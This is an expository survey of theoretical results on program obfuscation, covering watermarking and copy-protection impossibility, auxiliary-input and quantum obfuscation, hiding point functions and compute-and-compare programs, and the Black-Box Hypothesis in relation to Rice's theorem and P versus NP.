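Cryptographers often prove a protocol secure assuming that everyone can query a random oracle, and then replace the oracle with a hash function whose code is public. Before 2001, they could hope that an obfuscated pseudorandom function would be a safe replacement, since its answers to queries look random.

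Barak and colleagues show how this can fail for Fiat and Shamir's standard method of signing. The method starts from a protocol in which a prover sends a first message a, receives a random challenge b, and sends an answer c. A signer can work without the other party by computing the challenge as b = h(m, x, a), where h is the oracle, m is the message and x is the signer's public key. A forger must choose the first message a before learning b. Someone who knew b in advance could choose a and c to fit it, as the protocol's zero-knowledge simulator does.

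To break the method, we choose a secret message m₀ and secret coins r₀, then run the simulator with these coins to get a matching triple (a₀, b₀, c₀). We define a function that returns b₀ on the input (m₀, x, a₀) and the value of an ordinary PRF on every other input. Because m₀ is random, a querier almost never hits the exception, so the function is still pseudorandom. But anyone who knows m₀ and r₀ can sign m₀ with a₀ and c₀, without the signing key. Finally, we make the function unobfuscatable, with m₀ and r₀ in its seed, so any public program for it reveals both.

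Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed in 1998 that some contrived protocols are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any efficiently computable function replaces the oracle. The example by Barak and colleagues uses a natural protocol with a contrived function. Barak later constructed arguably natural protocols that fail with every efficiently computable function.

### Watermarks that the extractor removes

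A vendor may want to hide a mark in each copy of a program to trace the source of pirated copies. Barak and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as a pair of keyed procedures. One adds a message to a program without changing what the program computes, and the other reads the message. The definition also requires that most programs count as unmarked.

The mark must also be hard to remove. Nothing can protect it if the function can be learned from queries, so the definition requires only that a pirate with the marked program has at most a negligibly better chance of producing an unmarked equivalent than someone with only query access has of producing any program for the function.

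No scheme meets this definition if one-way functions exist. Given a marked copy of U, the extractor returns the original source, which is almost certainly unmarked. Someone who can only query U can't produce any program for it. The result holds for efficient schemes without any assumption.

Barak and colleagues also considered a much weaker requirement, that for every pirate there is some program on which the pirate sometimes fails. Even this is incompatible with efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides which of two equally long programs for the same function was obfuscated. The pirate obfuscates the marked program. If the mark survived, the vendor's reading procedure would distinguish the result from an obfuscation of the unmarked original padded to the same length, which indistinguishability obfuscation rules out.

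The conflict disappears if marking may change the function slightly. A vendor could then alter the output on one random input and use an obfuscator to hide the change.

### Auxiliary input

All of these examples contain a copy of U, which no engineer would include in a real signature program. In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai obtained results about functions without a copy of U by strengthening the definition of obfuscation. Their definition gives the reader of the code extra information, called auxiliary input. The simulator receives it too, and must still match the reader by querying the function.

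They argue that obfuscation has to meet this stronger definition to be useful in practice. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later, she gives him another that decrypts only her messages about recruiting. Both programs contain her decryption key, so when Bob studies one, the other is auxiliary input that depends on the same secret. If the second program came from Carol, who has her own key, it would be independent auxiliary input. Formally, auxiliary input is independent if it is fixed before the function is drawn at random from its family.

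A filter function reveals a value f(x) only to someone who also submits a solution to the puzzle x. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that, for independent auxiliary input, filter functions are impossible to obfuscate if f comes from a family of pseudorandom functions and the puzzles are NP-complete. Their proof needs no unproved assumption.

Their result for dependent auxiliary input covers a much broader class, functions with high pseudo-entropy, but it proves only that at least one of two statements is true. Either nobody can obfuscate any family of such functions, or nobody can obfuscate certain programs that reveal a secret bit to anyone who solves a public puzzle.

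### Pseudo-entropy and short programs

A family of functions has pseudo-entropy at least p if there is a set I of polynomially many inputs on which the function's values could be replaced with a random list without any efficient querier noticing. The list must have min-entropy at least p, meaning that no particular list has probability above 2^−p. The pseudo-entropy is super-polynomial if such a set exists for every polynomial p.

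Every family of pseudorandom functions satisfies this. If each output is a single bit, the outputs on any p inputs look like p fair coin tosses, even if p is a million and the key has only 128 bits. Goldwasser and Kalai showed that secure encryption and randomized signatures also satisfy it if they get their randomness from a pseudorandom function.

High pseudo-entropy makes a function impossible for a querier to compress. Suppose an obfuscated program O(f) has a million bits, k = 128, and I is chosen so that the values of f on I have pseudo-entropy 1,000,128. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit programs, and each matches a truly random list with probability at most 2^−1,000,128, so the chance that any of them matches is at most 2^−128. A querier can look up every value of f on I but can't write a million-bit program that produces them, whereas a reader of O(f) already has one.

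*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) uses this difference to prove two impossibility theorems. The theorem for dependent auxiliary input assumes witness encryption, which encrypts a bit under a puzzle. Anyone who has a solution to the puzzle can decrypt the bit, but if no solution exists, the bit stays hidden. Here the puzzle is to find a program of at most a million bits that gives the right values on I, and the auxiliary input is a random bit encrypted under this puzzle. The reader can decrypt the bit because O(f) is a solution. The querier would not notice if the true values were replaced with a random list. After that replacement, the puzzle almost certainly has no solution, so the encryption hides the bit.

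The theorem for independent auxiliary input assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Let G_s be a pseudorandom function with a secret key s and one-bit outputs. The auxiliary input is an obfuscated version of the following program:

K_s(P) = G_s(the values of P on I), for any program P of a million bits.

The reader runs K_s on O(f) and gets the bit G_s(f(I)), where f(I) is the list of values of f on I. The querier can learn f(I) but has no key for G_s, and K_s takes only programs as input.

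To prove that the querier can't guess the bit, Bitansky and colleagues again replace f(I) with a random list Y. They then replace the key s with a punctured key, which gives the right value of G_s everywhere except at Y and leaves the value at Y looking random. Except with probability 2^−128, no million-bit program produces Y, so replacing the key doesn't change the outputs of K_s. The indistinguishability obfuscator therefore hides the replacement, and the querier now has no information about the bit.

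K_s serves much the same purpose as D in the original construction. Barak and colleagues had to build D into the function, but K_s is a separate program that can be written before f is chosen. The theorem therefore applies to every family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, including all pseudorandom functions.

### Why this is weaker than extraction from code alone

The extractor for U recovers γ, which the function alone determines, whereas the bit G_s(f(I)) also depends on s. Anyone who knows s can calculate this bit from queries to f, so the code of f contains no secret here that queries can't reveal. The code only serves as a valid input to K_s. With witness encryption, the code lets its holder decrypt a bit that someone else encrypted. That bit can be a secret property of f, but only if the person who prepared the auxiliary input already knew it. Neither theorem implies that someone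 could find the key of an ordinary obfuscated PRF by reading its code.

The theorems also don't show that obfuscators for ordinary PRFs fail the 2001 definition, which allows a different simulator for each reader. Building the auxiliary input into the reader would let the reader work from the code alone. But as Goldwasser and Kalai point out, a simulator for that reader could have the answer to a hard computation on the auxiliary input built in. Here that answer would be s, and the simulator could use it to calculate the bit from queries.

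Such a simulator exists, but it may be impossible to find. Bitansky and colleagues consider this a weakness of the 2001 definition, which gives no way to obtain a simulator for a given reader. A stronger definition requires one universal simulator that works for every reader, given the reader's code. They prove that this is equivalent to security with auxiliary input. The auxiliary input is dependent if the simulator must succeed for every function in the family, and independent if it must succeed for a random one. Therefore, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no obfuscator for a family of pseudorandom functions can have a universal simulator. Obfuscators that meet only the 2001 definition remain possible for families not designed to leak.

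### Programs in the form of quantum states

The extractor needs a list of gates, which every classical program provides. A quantum obfuscator would instead turn a classical circuit into a quantum state ρ. A public interpreter J would take ρ and an input x and return the circuit's output on x. Such a state might hide more than a program does, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one generally disturbs it.

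Alagic and Fefferman (2016), in *On quantum obfuscation*, proved the first impossibility results of this kind. They ruled out general obfuscators that give the reader more than one obfuscated state, or a quantum circuit that the reader can run repeatedly. They didn't rule out obfuscators that give the reader a single uncloneable state, because the 2001 extractor runs the program once for every gate and one run might use up the state. Another obstacle is that the interpreter contains quantum gates, which Hom can't compute.

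In 2020, Alagic, Brakerski, Dulek and Schaffner solved both problems in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits*. They replace Hom with quantum fully homomorphic encryption. The reader encrypts the state ρ and runs J on the encrypted state and an encryption of α, which produces an encryption of the circuit's output on α. The reader doesn't need a list of gates for the obfuscated program, because J is public and ρ is only an input to it.

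The reader can reuse ρ because the circuit's answers are classical and always the same. They run J without intermediate measurements, copy the answer, and then run J backwards. If J's output is within distance ε of the correct answer, this restores ρ to within 2√ε. For ε = 10^−12, the disturbance is at most 2 × 10^−6.

This may not work after an encrypted run, because the output can be a superposition of many ciphertexts for the same answer, and copying one of them out can damage the state. The reader therefore leaves the encrypted run until last and collects everything else first. The circuit they attack has three modes, much like the one in Zhandry's lecture notes, and the attack has four steps:

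1. Run J in the first mode to get an encryption of α and a small obfuscated program that checks whether a ciphertext decrypts to β.
2. Run J repeatedly in the second mode to get the public key for the homomorphic encryption, one block at a time.
3. Encrypt ρ and run J on it homomorphically in the third mode, which computes the point function. This gives an encryption of β.
4. Run the checking program on the result.

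The program outputs yes for the point function and no for the all-zero function. A querier can't tell the two functions apart, even with quantum queries that submit many inputs in superposition.

Retrieving the key in blocks avoids a size problem like the one that first prevented D from reading a circuit containing D. A deeper interpreter needs a longer key, and a larger circuit may need a deeper interpreter, so a circuit that printed the whole key at once might never be large enough. The length of a single block, however, doesn't depend on the interpreter's depth.

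The proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers. LWE is the problem of solving a system of linear equations with small random errors added. Obfuscating the checking program requires a stronger version of this assumption than the homomorphic encryption does. Under the stronger assumption, the theorem rules out even obfuscators that take unlimited time or have a small constant error. Barak and colleagues needed no assumption to rule out efficient classical obfuscators.

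The same work shows that even point functions with long outputs cannot be turned into secure quantum states if the reader receives the encryption of α, the public key and the checking program as auxiliary input. Classical obfuscators for such functions exist and tolerate auxiliary input as long as α remains hard to predict. The checking program breaks this condition because it contains the decryption key, and its protection fails once the reader also has a program for the point function.

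### Recovering classical code from a quantum program

The attack above yields one bit, which is enough to contradict VBB. Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, independently obtained a stronger form of extraction by constructing circuits they call "de-quantumizable". Given any efficient quantum implementation of such a circuit, a quantum computer can efficiently recover a classical circuit for the same function. Someone with only query access can't produce even a quantum implementation.

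Ananth and La Placa's proof assumes that LWE is hard for quantum computers and that quantum fully homomorphic encryption exists. Known schemes of the required kind also need the assumption that it is safe to encrypt a secret key under its own public key. Alagic and his co-authors avoid this assumption by splitting the key into blocks, and they suggest that the same technique might remove it from Ananth and La Placa's proof.

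Ananth and La Placa were interested in software piracy. In 2009, Scott Aaronson had proposed quantum copy-protection, in which a vendor sells a program as a quantum state that the buyer can run but not duplicate. Like watermarking, this can't work for learnable functions. It also fails for some unlearnable ones, those computed by de-quantumizable circuits, because the buyer can recover classical code from the state and copy it freely. Software leasing has a weaker goal, that a user who returns the state at the end of the lease should have no working copy left. The same attack defeats it, because the user can extract the code before returning the state.

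For copy-protection, the objection that such functions are contrived carries more weight. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes the programs of Ananth and La Placa as contrived, and researchers have since found ways to protect some useful programs. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023) cites copy-protection schemes for signing, decrypting and evaluating pseudorandom functions, none of which relies on an oracle. The impossibility result only rules out a method that works for every unlearnable program, so a vendor can still choose a signature scheme that suits copy-protection.

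Alagic and his co-authors left open whether the reader can recover ρ after the encrypted run. If so, the circuit could check for β itself, and the proof would no longer need the stronger version of the LWE assumption. They also asked whether quantum states can hide any class of circuits that classical obfuscation can't, as nobody knew of an example in 2020.

Their theorem does not affect indistinguishability obfuscation, which is a weaker notion, but the quantum version of it is much less mature than the classical one, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). Researchers have built obfuscators for quantum programs that almost always give the same output for a given input, but the security proofs rely on an oracle. In one of these constructions, classical indistinguishability obfuscation could replace the oracle, but only heuristically. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability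 Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) examines a possible reason for the slow progress. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient test could show that it fails, as with the assumption that factoring is hard. Separations of this kind usually rule out a standard type of security proof but leave open whether the obfuscator can exist.

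## Functions whose code can be made to reveal nothing extra

The impossibility results rule out an obfuscator that works for every program, but obfuscators for particular kinds of function remain possible. Some functions are so simple that queries reveal everything about them. Others are impossible to learn from queries, but cryptographers can write code for them that reveals no more than the answers do.

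### Learning a linear function from n + 1 queries

A linear function over bits has the form

f(x) = Mx ⊕ c,

where M is a secret table of bits with n columns, one for each input bit, and c is a secret string. Each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. On the all-zero input, f returns c. On an input with a single 1 in position i, it returns column i of M, XORed with c. A querier therefore needs one query for c and one for each column.

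Here are the four queries for a function with three input bits and two output bits:

| Query | Reply | Reply ⊕ c |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 10 | (the reply is c) |
| 100 | 00 | 10 |
| 010 | 11 | 01 |
| 001 | 01 | 11 |

The last column of the table lists the columns of M, so the first output bit is 1 ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₃ and the second is x₂ ⊕ x₃. The querier can therefore predict that f(111) = 10 without querying that input. With 128 input bits, 129 queries are enough to write a program that is correct on all 2^128 inputs.

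If someone can learn enough from querying a function to write a program for it, an obfuscator can publish that program. In *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai call such functions "trivially obfuscatable". Their examples include single logic gates and single threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough.

### Hiding a password by storing its hash

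Queries can't identify a point function with a random secret input α, because the answers are almost certain to be all zeros. But an ordinary program for the function contains α, so anyone who reads the code can find it. Login systems avoid this problem by storing a hash of the password instead of the password itself. In 2004, Lynn and colleagues proved that this practice satisfies the VBB definition if the hash function is a random oracle.

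The obfuscated program stores r = R(α), where r is 2k bits long. On input x, it computes R(x) and outputs 1 if the result equals r, and 0 otherwise. Another input could have the same hash as α, but there are fewer than 2^k other inputs, and each matches with probability 2^−2k. For k = 128, the chance that the program gives a wrong output on any input is below 2^−128.

To prove security, Lynn and colleagues describe a simulator that can query the point function but doesn't know α:

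1. It picks a random string r and gives the reader a program containing r.
2. Whenever the reader asks for the hash of a string q, the simulator queries the point function on q.
3. If the answer is 1, it replies with r. Otherwise it replies with a new random string.

The simulation is perfect because the reader sees exactly what they would see with the real program and a real random oracle. VBB guarantees that having the code makes a password no easier to find than querying the program does, but people can still find a guessable password by trying guesses.

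The program C from the original construction also outputs a string β on input α. To hide β, the obfuscator chooses a random string ψ, computes R(ψ, α) and splits the result into a test value a and a mask b. It stores ψ, a and β ⊕ b. Someone who enters α passes the test, recomputes b and uses it to recover β.

The string ψ, which engineers call a salt, also matters when a reader has several programs. Without it, two programs with the same password would contain the same hash, so the reader would see that the passwords match. Someone who could only query the programs would almost never discover this.

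### Replacing the random oracle

A real hash function has public code, so a proof about a random oracle doesn't cover it. Wee (2005) explains in *On Obfuscating Point Functions* that standard cryptographic tools aren't enough either. A one-way permutation, for example, is hard to invert but may still reveal the first bit of α. In 1997, Canetti found a solution that relied on a strong variant of the Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is standard in public-key cryptography.

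Wee's solution assumes a permutation π that is much harder to invert than usual, in that no polynomial-size circuit can invert it on more than polynomially many inputs. The obfuscator applies π to α 3k − 1 times in succession. For α and each result, it stores a random selection of bit positions and the XOR of the bits at those positions. A wrong input matches each stored XOR with probability 1/2, so it matches all 3k with probability 2^−3k.

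The proof has to account for readers who try particular passwords on the program, perhaps a thousand favorites. Wee shows that for any efficient reader, the stored bits noticeably affect the reader's behavior for only polynomially many values of α. If there were more, one could use the reader to invert π more often than the proof assumes is possible. The simulator has a list of these values and queries each one. If it finds α, it can build the obfuscated program itself; otherwise, it gives the reader random bits.

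This meets a slightly weaker definition than VBB, in which the simulator may need more time to match the reader more closely. The impossibility proof for general circuits also applies to this definition. Wee's method also handles outputs of only about log k bits, which are too short to hold β. Canetti and Dakdouk's *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* constructs obfuscators for longer outputs.

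Any proof that point functions can be obfuscated needs some strong assumption. Wee, crediting Luca Trevisan, considers what would happen if an algorithm could solve circuit satisfiability, which means deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1, much faster than by trying every input. Suppose α is zero except in its first ℓ bits, where 2^ℓ is slightly larger than any polynomial in k. A reader can fix the other input bits of the obfuscated program at zero and use the algorithm to check whether any remaining input that starts with 1 makes it output 1, which reveals the first bit of α. A querier would have to try more than polynomially many inputs to find that bit, so if such an algorithm existed, no obfuscator could hide point functions.

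If the algorithm ran in polynomial time on every circuit, a reader could recover all of α this way, one bit at a time, and point functions would then be unobfuscatable.

### Compute-and-compare programs

A point function compares its input with a secret. A compute-and-compare program first performs a computation f, which may also be secret, and compares the result with a secret target y:

CC[f, y](x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

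For example, f might select certain bits of x, so that the program checks whether those bits have the right values. Or f might decrypt x with a built-in key. Storing a hash of y would hide y but leave f visible.

*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) showed how to hide both f and y, assuming that learning with errors is hard. *Lockable Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and Waters) independently presented essentially the same construction, in a version that reveals a secret message when f(x) = y.

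The basic construction assigns two large matrices to each output bit of f, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. They look random, but the obfuscator chooses them so that the matrices for the bits of y add up to zero. If y = 10, for instance,

A₁,₁ + A₂,₀ = 0,

where the first index is the position of the bit and the second is its value. The published program lets anyone evaluate f on an input x, but each output bit appears only as S·A plus a small error, where A is the matrix for that bit's value. The matrix S depends on x and is the same for all output bits. The user adds up the results. If f(x) = y, the sum is close to S·0 = 0. Otherwise it is almost certainly far from zero.

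If y is random enough, the matrices with the hidden zero sum are practically indistinguishable from independent random ones. The hardness of learning with errors then ensures that the program reveals nothing about f.

This works directly only for fairly simple functions. For any other efficient function, the obfuscator encrypts f with fully homomorphic encryption and publishes the ciphertext. It then uses the basic construction to hide a small program that decrypts a ciphertext and compares the result with y. The user evaluates f on x in encrypted form and runs the small program on the resulting ciphertext.

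The security guarantee holds on average over random choices of y, whereas the original VBB definition covers every program. Wichs and Zirdelis require y to have enough pseudo-entropy, meaning it must look sufficiently random even to someone who knows f. The guarantee also holds against an attacker with auxiliary input, provided y still looks sufficiently random to someone who has both f and that input.

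Under this condition, a querier almost always sees only zeros. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* points out that the simulator therefore needs no queries, since it can assume every answer is zero. The programs are useful because some people know more about y than others. Someone with the right credentials can get the program to output 1, while everyone else learns nothing about what it checks.

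### Why C and D are safe only apart

The program C is a point function with output β, so an obfuscator can hide it. The simple version of D, which takes another program P as input, is a compute-and-compare program. It computes f(P) = P(α) and outputs 1 if the result equals the target β. Since β is random and unrelated to α, the obfuscator of Wichs and Zirdelis can hide D as well.

Yet anyone who has both obfuscated programs can run one on the other and see that they belong together. This doesn't contradict the security guarantee for D, because the obfuscated C counts as auxiliary input. Someone who knew f would know α and could run it through the obfuscated C to get β. The target would then no longer look random to them, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

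Whether an obfuscator can hide a secret depends on what else the function does. A program can safely contain C along with any function that is learnable by queries. Lynn and colleagues prove this with a simulator that learns the extra function and writes its code. But no obfuscator can hide C#D if D is the circuit that computes gates on encrypted bits, because D lets the reader use C's code.

Lynn and colleagues also combined many point functions safely. In their example, an access-control system, users move through a network of checkpoints and enter a password at each step. There may be exponentially many valid routes, too many to list, so the obfuscator gives each checkpoint a random key. One checkpoint's key and the right password together unlock the next checkpoint's key, so the program needs only one hashed entry per connection between checkpoints.

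The combined program still lets users test passwords one at a time. If a document requires five passwords and an attacker has narrowed each to 10,000 candidates, they need at most 50,000 attempts, although there are 10^20 combinations. For rules whose general form is public, Lynn and colleagues give another scheme that prevents this attack.

Even learnable functions can become unobfuscatable if a program feeds the output of one into the next. A single layer of threshold gates can be learned completely from queries. But if factoring is hard, a constant number of such layers can compute Barak and colleagues' unobfuscatable function family. Someone querying the program sees only the last layer's output, so they can't learn each layer separately.

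### Three groups of functions

These results suggest the following arrangement:

| Group | What queries reveal | What the best-hidden code reveals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | Enough to write a program | Nothing more | Linear functions over bits |
| Unlearnable but hideable | Individual answers | Nothing more, under the assumptions above | Point functions, compute-and-compare programs with random targets |
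| Unobfuscatable | Individual answers, but not the secret | The secret and the entire source | The circuit U, ciphers built around U |

The middle group exists only because the VBB definition limits the reader to one bit of output. Wee considers the stronger definition, in which a simulator must produce a program that no efficient test can distinguish from the obfuscated one. A test can run the program on any particular input and check the answer, so for each input, the simulator must usually produce a program that answers correctly. A querier could then run the simulator many times and take a majority vote to get a program that is right on every input, so only learnable functions are obfuscatable under this definition.

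The schemes that satisfy stronger conditions for unlearnable functions avoid this argument. The simulator controls the random oracle in the proof by Lynn and colleagues, while the target is random in the proof by Wichs and Zirdelis, so it can't be built into a test.

The depth of a function's circuit gives some guidance about its group, though the circuit's size doesn't determine it. Wee lists three classes of constant-depth circuits. If each gate has at most two inputs, each output bit depends on only a few input bits, and queries can reveal the whole function. If factoring is hard, the class with threshold gates contains an unobfuscatable family. The class between these two uses AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Its circuits can compute point functions but not pseudorandom functions, so the 2001 technique doesn't apply. Wee left open whether an obfuscator could handle this whole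 class. Lynn and colleagues noted in 2004 that the impossibility results didn't rule out obfuscators for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states.

Another partly explored class is evasive functions, which output zero on any fixed input with overwhelming probability over the choice of function. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues proved positive and negative results about them in *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (2014). No obfuscator can handle all evasive functions if the reader may have auxiliary input. According to Wichs and Zirdelis, compute-and-compare programs were the first large subclass for which anyone found an obfuscator. They described the general question of which classes can be obfuscated as open.

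Ordinary ciphers and pseudorandom functions are harder to classify. Bitansky and colleagues showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, every obfuscator for pseudorandom functions fails against an attacker with suitable auxiliary input, but their result doesn't give a way to extract the key from code alone. Engineers have published programs meant to hide the keys of the standard ciphers DES and AES. Attackers broke these programs, but that doesn't show that every program for the cipher reveals the key. Saxena and Wyseur (2008) note in *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* that the attacks leave open whether a secure version exists.

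A family of functions might also belong to none of the three groups if every obfuscator for it fails against some reader but no single extractor works on all its implementations.

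## Yes-or-no properties of a circuit and the Black-Box Hypothesis

The unobfuscatable family doesn't settle whether code is more useful than queries for deciding a property defined for every circuit, such as whether the circuit ever outputs 1. The 2001 paper also raised this question, as a finite version of a theorem that Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis.

### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of Turing machines. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a program computes the successor function, x + 1.

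The theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose we had a test for the successor function and wanted to know whether a machine M ever stops on an input w. We could write a program that takes a number x, runs M on w, ignores the result, and outputs x + 1. If M stops, this program computes the successor function. If M runs forever, the program never outputs anything. We could therefore use the test to decide whether M stops, which no algorithm can do in general. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theorem to recurrent neural networks, which feed their own state back in at each step.

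### A version for circuits

A circuit always stops, so anyone can decide any semantic property of it by writing out its table of 2^n rows. The open question is how quickly someone can decide such a property. Some non-trivial semantic properties take only polynomial time, such as whether the circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input, which one run decides.

Borchert and Stephan, who pointed this out, considered only properties that depend on how many inputs give the output 1. They proved that all non-trivial properties of this kind are hard to decide, and other researchers later strengthened the result. Barak and colleagues considered all semantic properties, but also counted a property as trivial if an efficient querier can decide it. Their conjecture is now called the Black-Box Hypothesis.

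Let L be the set of circuits that have some semantic property. Suppose an efficient randomized algorithm can read any circuit C and decide, with error probability at most 1/3, whether C belongs to L. According to the hypothesis, there is then an efficient querier S such that

- Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] > 2/3 if C is in L, and
- Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 0] > 2/3 if C is not in L.

As in the definition of VBB, S receives the size of the circuit. If a function has only circuits of size close to 2^n, S has enough time to query every input, so having the code can give a large advantage over querying the function only when the function has much smaller circuits.

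If a VBB obfuscator for all circuits existed, the hypothesis would follow. Obfuscating C doesn't change its semantic properties, so the algorithm that decides L would give the right answer on O(C), and its simulator would give the same answer using only queries to C. The impossibility theorem rules out this proof, but the hypothesis could still be true.

### Satisfiability and P versus NP

Satisfiability, or whether some input makes a circuit output 1, is a semantic property and is hard to decide by queries. A querier would have to tell the all-zero function from a point function, which outputs 1 on only one secret n-bit input, and q queries find that input with probability at most q/2^n.

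If the hypothesis is true, reading the circuit can't make satisfiability easy either, so no efficient algorithm can decide it. But if P = NP, every yes-or-no problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve, including satisfiability. A proof of the Black-Box Hypothesis would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

If P = NP, satisfiability is a counterexample to the hypothesis. Even if P ≠ NP, the hypothesis could be false, because some other property might be easy to decide from code but hard to decide from queries.

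### The version with a promise

The unobfuscatable family refutes a more general form of the hypothesis, which covers promise problems. A promise problem consists of a set of yes-instances and a set of no-instances. An algorithm must answer these correctly and may answer anything on other inputs.

Barak and colleagues define the yes-instances as all circuits that compute the same function as some source circuit in the family whose secret γ starts with 1. The no-instances are defined the same way, except that γ starts with 0. The extractor finds γ from any of these circuits, but an efficient algorithm that can only query the circuit can't predict γ's first bit noticeably better than by guessing. So if one-way functions exist, the promise version of the Black-Box Hypothesis is false.

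The full hypothesis requires a semantic property of all circuits, meaning one that depends only on the function a circuit computes. "The extractor finds a γ that starts with 1" is not such a property. On circuits outside the family, the extractor still outputs something, but the output may depend on how the gates are arranged, so two circuits for the same function could get different answers.

We can make the property semantic by answering no for every circuit outside the family. But someone who has run the extractor must then also check that the circuit agrees with the recovered source on all 2^n inputs, because random tests could miss a single input where they differ.

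An argument from *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* by Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) shows that deciding the repaired property would make satisfiability easy. To find out whether a circuit C is satisfiable, draw a circuit f from the family whose γ starts with 1. Then choose a random function h on a few extra input bits y. There should be few enough of these for the table of h to have polynomial size, but enough for h to need a larger circuit than any function in the family. Now build

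D(x, y) = (C(x) AND h(y)) ⊕ f(x, y),

where the XOR affects only the first output bit of f. If C is unsatisfiable, D computes the same function as f and has the property. If C outputs 1 on some input a, then fixing x = a leaves h(y) ⊕ f(a, y), which needs a large circuit because h does. In that case D computes no function in the family and lacks the property.

An efficient test for the property would therefore decide satisfiability. But satisfiability is hard if one-way functions exist, and the family's unlearnability depends on their existence. So this repair can't produce a counterexample to the full hypothesis, though another way of extending the property to all circuits might.

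Barak and colleagues also looked to Rice's theorem for guidance and tried three ways of adding a promise to it. The simplest version is false, and only one of the two more careful versions is true.

### Counterexamples with a sensitive input

Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false if and only if satisfiability is fairly easy. They prove this for counterexamples of a particular kind.

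The table of a function on n-bit inputs is a string of 2^n bits, one for each input. The sensitivity of a property at a function f is the number of positions in the table where flipping the bit would change whether f has the property. Satisfiability has the maximum sensitivity, 2^n, at the all-zero function, because changing any 0 to a 1 makes the function satisfiable. High sensitivity makes a property hard to decide by querying the function, because a querier would have to check most of the sensitive positions to be confident that none has been flipped.

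In the theorem, 2^o(n) stands for sizes whose exponent grows more slowly than n, such as 2^√n. For n = 400, 2^√n is about a million, whereas 2^n has 121 digits. Suppose an efficient algorithm can decide a property from circuits, and there is a constant c > 0 such that, for almost every n, the property has sensitivity at least 2^(cn) at some function with a circuit of size 2^o(n). Then for each n, some circuit of size 2^o(n) decides satisfiability for all n-input circuits of size up to 2^o(n). This would refute a form of the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time.

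To test whether C is satisfiable, the proof uses a small circuit for f and the algorithm that decides the property:

1. Isolate one solution. A method by Valiant and Vazirani adds random parity conditions to C and produces a list of n circuits. If C has no solution, neither does any circuit on the list. If C has solutions, then with probability at least 1/2 some circuit on the list has exactly one.
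2. Choose a random n-bit string r and replace each circuit C_i(x) on the list with C_i(x ⊕ r). This moves a single solution to a random position.
3. XOR each result with the circuit for f. This leaves f unchanged if C_i has no solution and flips one bit of its table if C_i has exactly one.
4. Run the algorithm for the property on each combined circuit. If any answer differs from the answer for f, report that C is satisfiable.

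For example, let n = 3 and take the property "at least three inputs give the output 1". Let f output 1 only on 000 and 001. Changing any of the six zeros in its table to a 1 gives f the property, so the sensitivity at f is 6. Suppose C has the single solution 001.

| Function | Table, from input 000 to 111 | Has the property? |
|---|---|---|
| f | 11000000 | No |
| f ⊕ C, without a shift | 10000000 | No |
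| f ⊕ C, shifted by r = 100 | 11000100 | Yes |

Without the shift, the solution falls on one of the two non-sensitive positions, so the test misses it. With a random shift, the test succeeds with probability 6/8.

In general, if the sensitivity is s, one attempt finds a solution with probability at least s/2^(n+1). A few repetitions are enough if s is a large fraction of 2^n. For smaller s, the proof uses an amplification method by Paturi and Pudlák, which raises the success probability enough while keeping the circuit's size at 2^o(n).

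The assumption is only that a suitable f exists for each n, so someone would have to supply its circuit. It follows that small circuits for satisfiability exist, but not that anyone knows how to find them.

Every non-trivial symmetric property, meaning one that depends only on the number of ones in the truth table, has a suitable f. The property has sensitivity at least 2^n/2 at some function f that outputs 1 exactly when x, read as a binary number, is below a fixed threshold, and such functions have small circuits. An efficient algorithm for any non-trivial symmetric property would therefore give polynomial-size circuits for satisfiability.

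The theorem doesn't cover a counterexample whose sensitive functions all need large circuits. In 2017 nobody even knew whether a property that requires exponentially many queries must be highly sensitive at some function. Hao Huang showed that it must be when he proved the sensitivity conjecture in 2019, but his proof doesn't guarantee that the function has a small circuit.

### Analysts that are too weak to run the code

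In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) varied both the kind of code and the power of what they call the analyst, the program that reads the code. They proved the hypothesis for some weak analysts without unproved assumptions.

One such class is AC0, the circuits of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers, whose AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Chapman and Williams use this limit to show that an AC0 analyst learns nothing about the function a general circuit computes.

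Their argument, which they call input switching, turns a string into a circuit. Suppose an AC0 analyst P decides some semantic property. We can assume that P answers 0 on circuits that always output 0, since otherwise we could reverse its answers. Suppose P answers 1 on some other circuit K with the same number of inputs. For any string y, define

D_y(x) = K(x) AND parity(y).

D_y is a general circuit that contains K, gates that compute parity, and the bits of y as constants. If y has an odd number of ones, D_y computes the same function as K, so P(D_y) = 1. If the number is even, D_y always outputs 0, so P(D_y) = 0. So P(D_y) is the parity of y.

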